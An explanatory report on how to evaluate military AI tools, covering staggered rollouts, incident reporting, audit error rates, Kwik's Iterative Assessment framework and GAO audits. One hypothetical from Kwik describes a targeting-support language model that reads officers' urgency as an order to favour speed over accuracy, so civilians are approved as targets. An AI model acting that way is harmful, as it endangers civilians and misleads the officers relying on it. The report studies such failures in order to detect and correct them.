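The simplest method is to compare a unit's decisions before and after it receives the tool. The main source of error is that other things change at the same time. If the unit gets the tool in April and wrong decisions fall from 12% to 7% by June, melting snow may account for some of the improvement. If a similar unit without the tool improved from 11% to 8% over the same months, the tool's effect is probably closer to two percentage points than five, assuming the two units would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

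Programmes can rarely equip every unit at once, so evaluators can compare the units that have the tool with those still waiting for it. For example, 12 units might receive the tool three at a time, in an order drawn by lot. This goes wrong mainly when commanders ignore the lot and send the tool to the best crews or the busiest sector first. Frequent updates are also a problem, because the last three units may receive a noticeably different tool from the first three.

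Incident and near-miss records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. The shared repository that senators proposed in June would have collected such records from many units. The main weakness of these records is incomplete reporting. Suppose mistakes fall from 50 a month to 32, while a new commander persuades operators to report half of them instead of a fifth. Reported mistakes rise from 10 to 16, and the unit appears to be getting worse. A commander who punished people for reporting could make a unit appear to be getting better.

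Evaluators can estimate the number of unreported mistakes by auditing a random sample of decisions, but auditors make mistakes too. If 2% of decisions are wrong and an auditor misjudges 5% of cases, the audit will show an error rate of 6.8%, and nearly three-quarters of those apparent errors will be the auditor's own. Auditors who rely on the same outdated file as the operator will miss real errors. A second auditor with separate evidence, such as photographs from the ground, can re-examine the cases the first auditor marked as wrong and a sample of the rest.

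### Learning from the first failure

Some faults appear only in use, however well a programme has tested its system. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, Kwik (2025) accepts that the first accident caused by such a fault may be unavoidable. Kwik argues that armed forces should still take all feasible steps to prevent a repeat.

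In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, several platoons use drones in the same region for a month. The drones kill civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from one angle, triggers a false identification. Testers had included local clothing but not that angle. In another case, officers under pressure write urgent questions to a language model that helps them analyse targets. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and many of the targets that officers approve turn out to be civilians. Nobody in either case was reckless, so a conventional inquiry might record only a series of accidents.

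Iterative Assessment has two parts. In the first, armed forces repeat the legal review of a system as they learn from its use, instead of doing it only once before adoption. Belgium already re-examines a weapon when relevant new information appears. In the second, commanders look for patterns across deployments and respond while operations continue. In the platoons' case, someone would have to collect their reports, notice what the incidents had in common, and restrict the drones or warn every unit that uses them.

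Kwik says the approach draws on Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability as evidence arrives. Some invented figures show why sharing reports matters. Suppose testers estimate a 2% chance that the drones have a hidden fault that would cause a false identification on one flight in 20. Without the fault, the rate is one flight in 1,000, so a false identification is 50 times more likely if the fault exists. If a platoon has a false identification on its first flight, the probability of the fault rises from 2% to about 50%. If a second platoon also has one on its first flight and the two share their reports, the probability rises to 98%. If they don't share them, each platoon may put its false identification down to bad luck.

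The method's main source of error is harm that nobody connects to the system. In the language-model case, an outside organisation revealed after a month that the targets had been civilians. Commanders who never learn whom they struck would have nothing to assess, and the drones' record would show no harm. Commanders can also react to the wrong cause, for example by banning flights near a market when the real trigger was the clothing.

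Kwik presents the framework as best practice, not as a legal duty, and assumes that armed forces have already carried out the required tests and reviews. Current doctrine already includes many of the practices, and Kwik thinks the difficulty is applying them consistently under operational pressure. For the image tool, that means giving someone the time to read reports from every unit and the power to restrict the tool the same day.

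### What auditors have checked

Public audits offer little evidence on whether defence AI programmes define the outcomes they want and track them. GAO's October 2026 audit counts AI uses, which measures activity rather than outcomes. Officials have admitted that projects do not always follow guidelines, but a programme can follow every guideline without improving any decisions. It is unclear whether any British audit from 2025 or 2026 has examined outcomes.

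The lack of department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, which GAO reported in 2023, helps to explain the gap. Courtney, a US naval officer who cites the finding, argues that the resulting problems persist across the services. Each service still decides for itself which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample must be and how much risk is acceptable. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy could adapt the model for ships' turbines without reading the evidence. Auditors would struggle to compare two programmes that define success differently, as would Congress to choose between them.

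The department's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems, according to Lugo and Davis. They also note that the software pathway already requires a value assessment, so programme managers can use it to define outcomes without waiting for new rules. The image tool's manager could use it to set a limit of 24 wrong nominations per 1,000 passing review in each climate, and to name an office outside the programme that will check. The manager should also measure the old tool's performance before anyone replaces it, because an auditor can't collect that baseline two years later.
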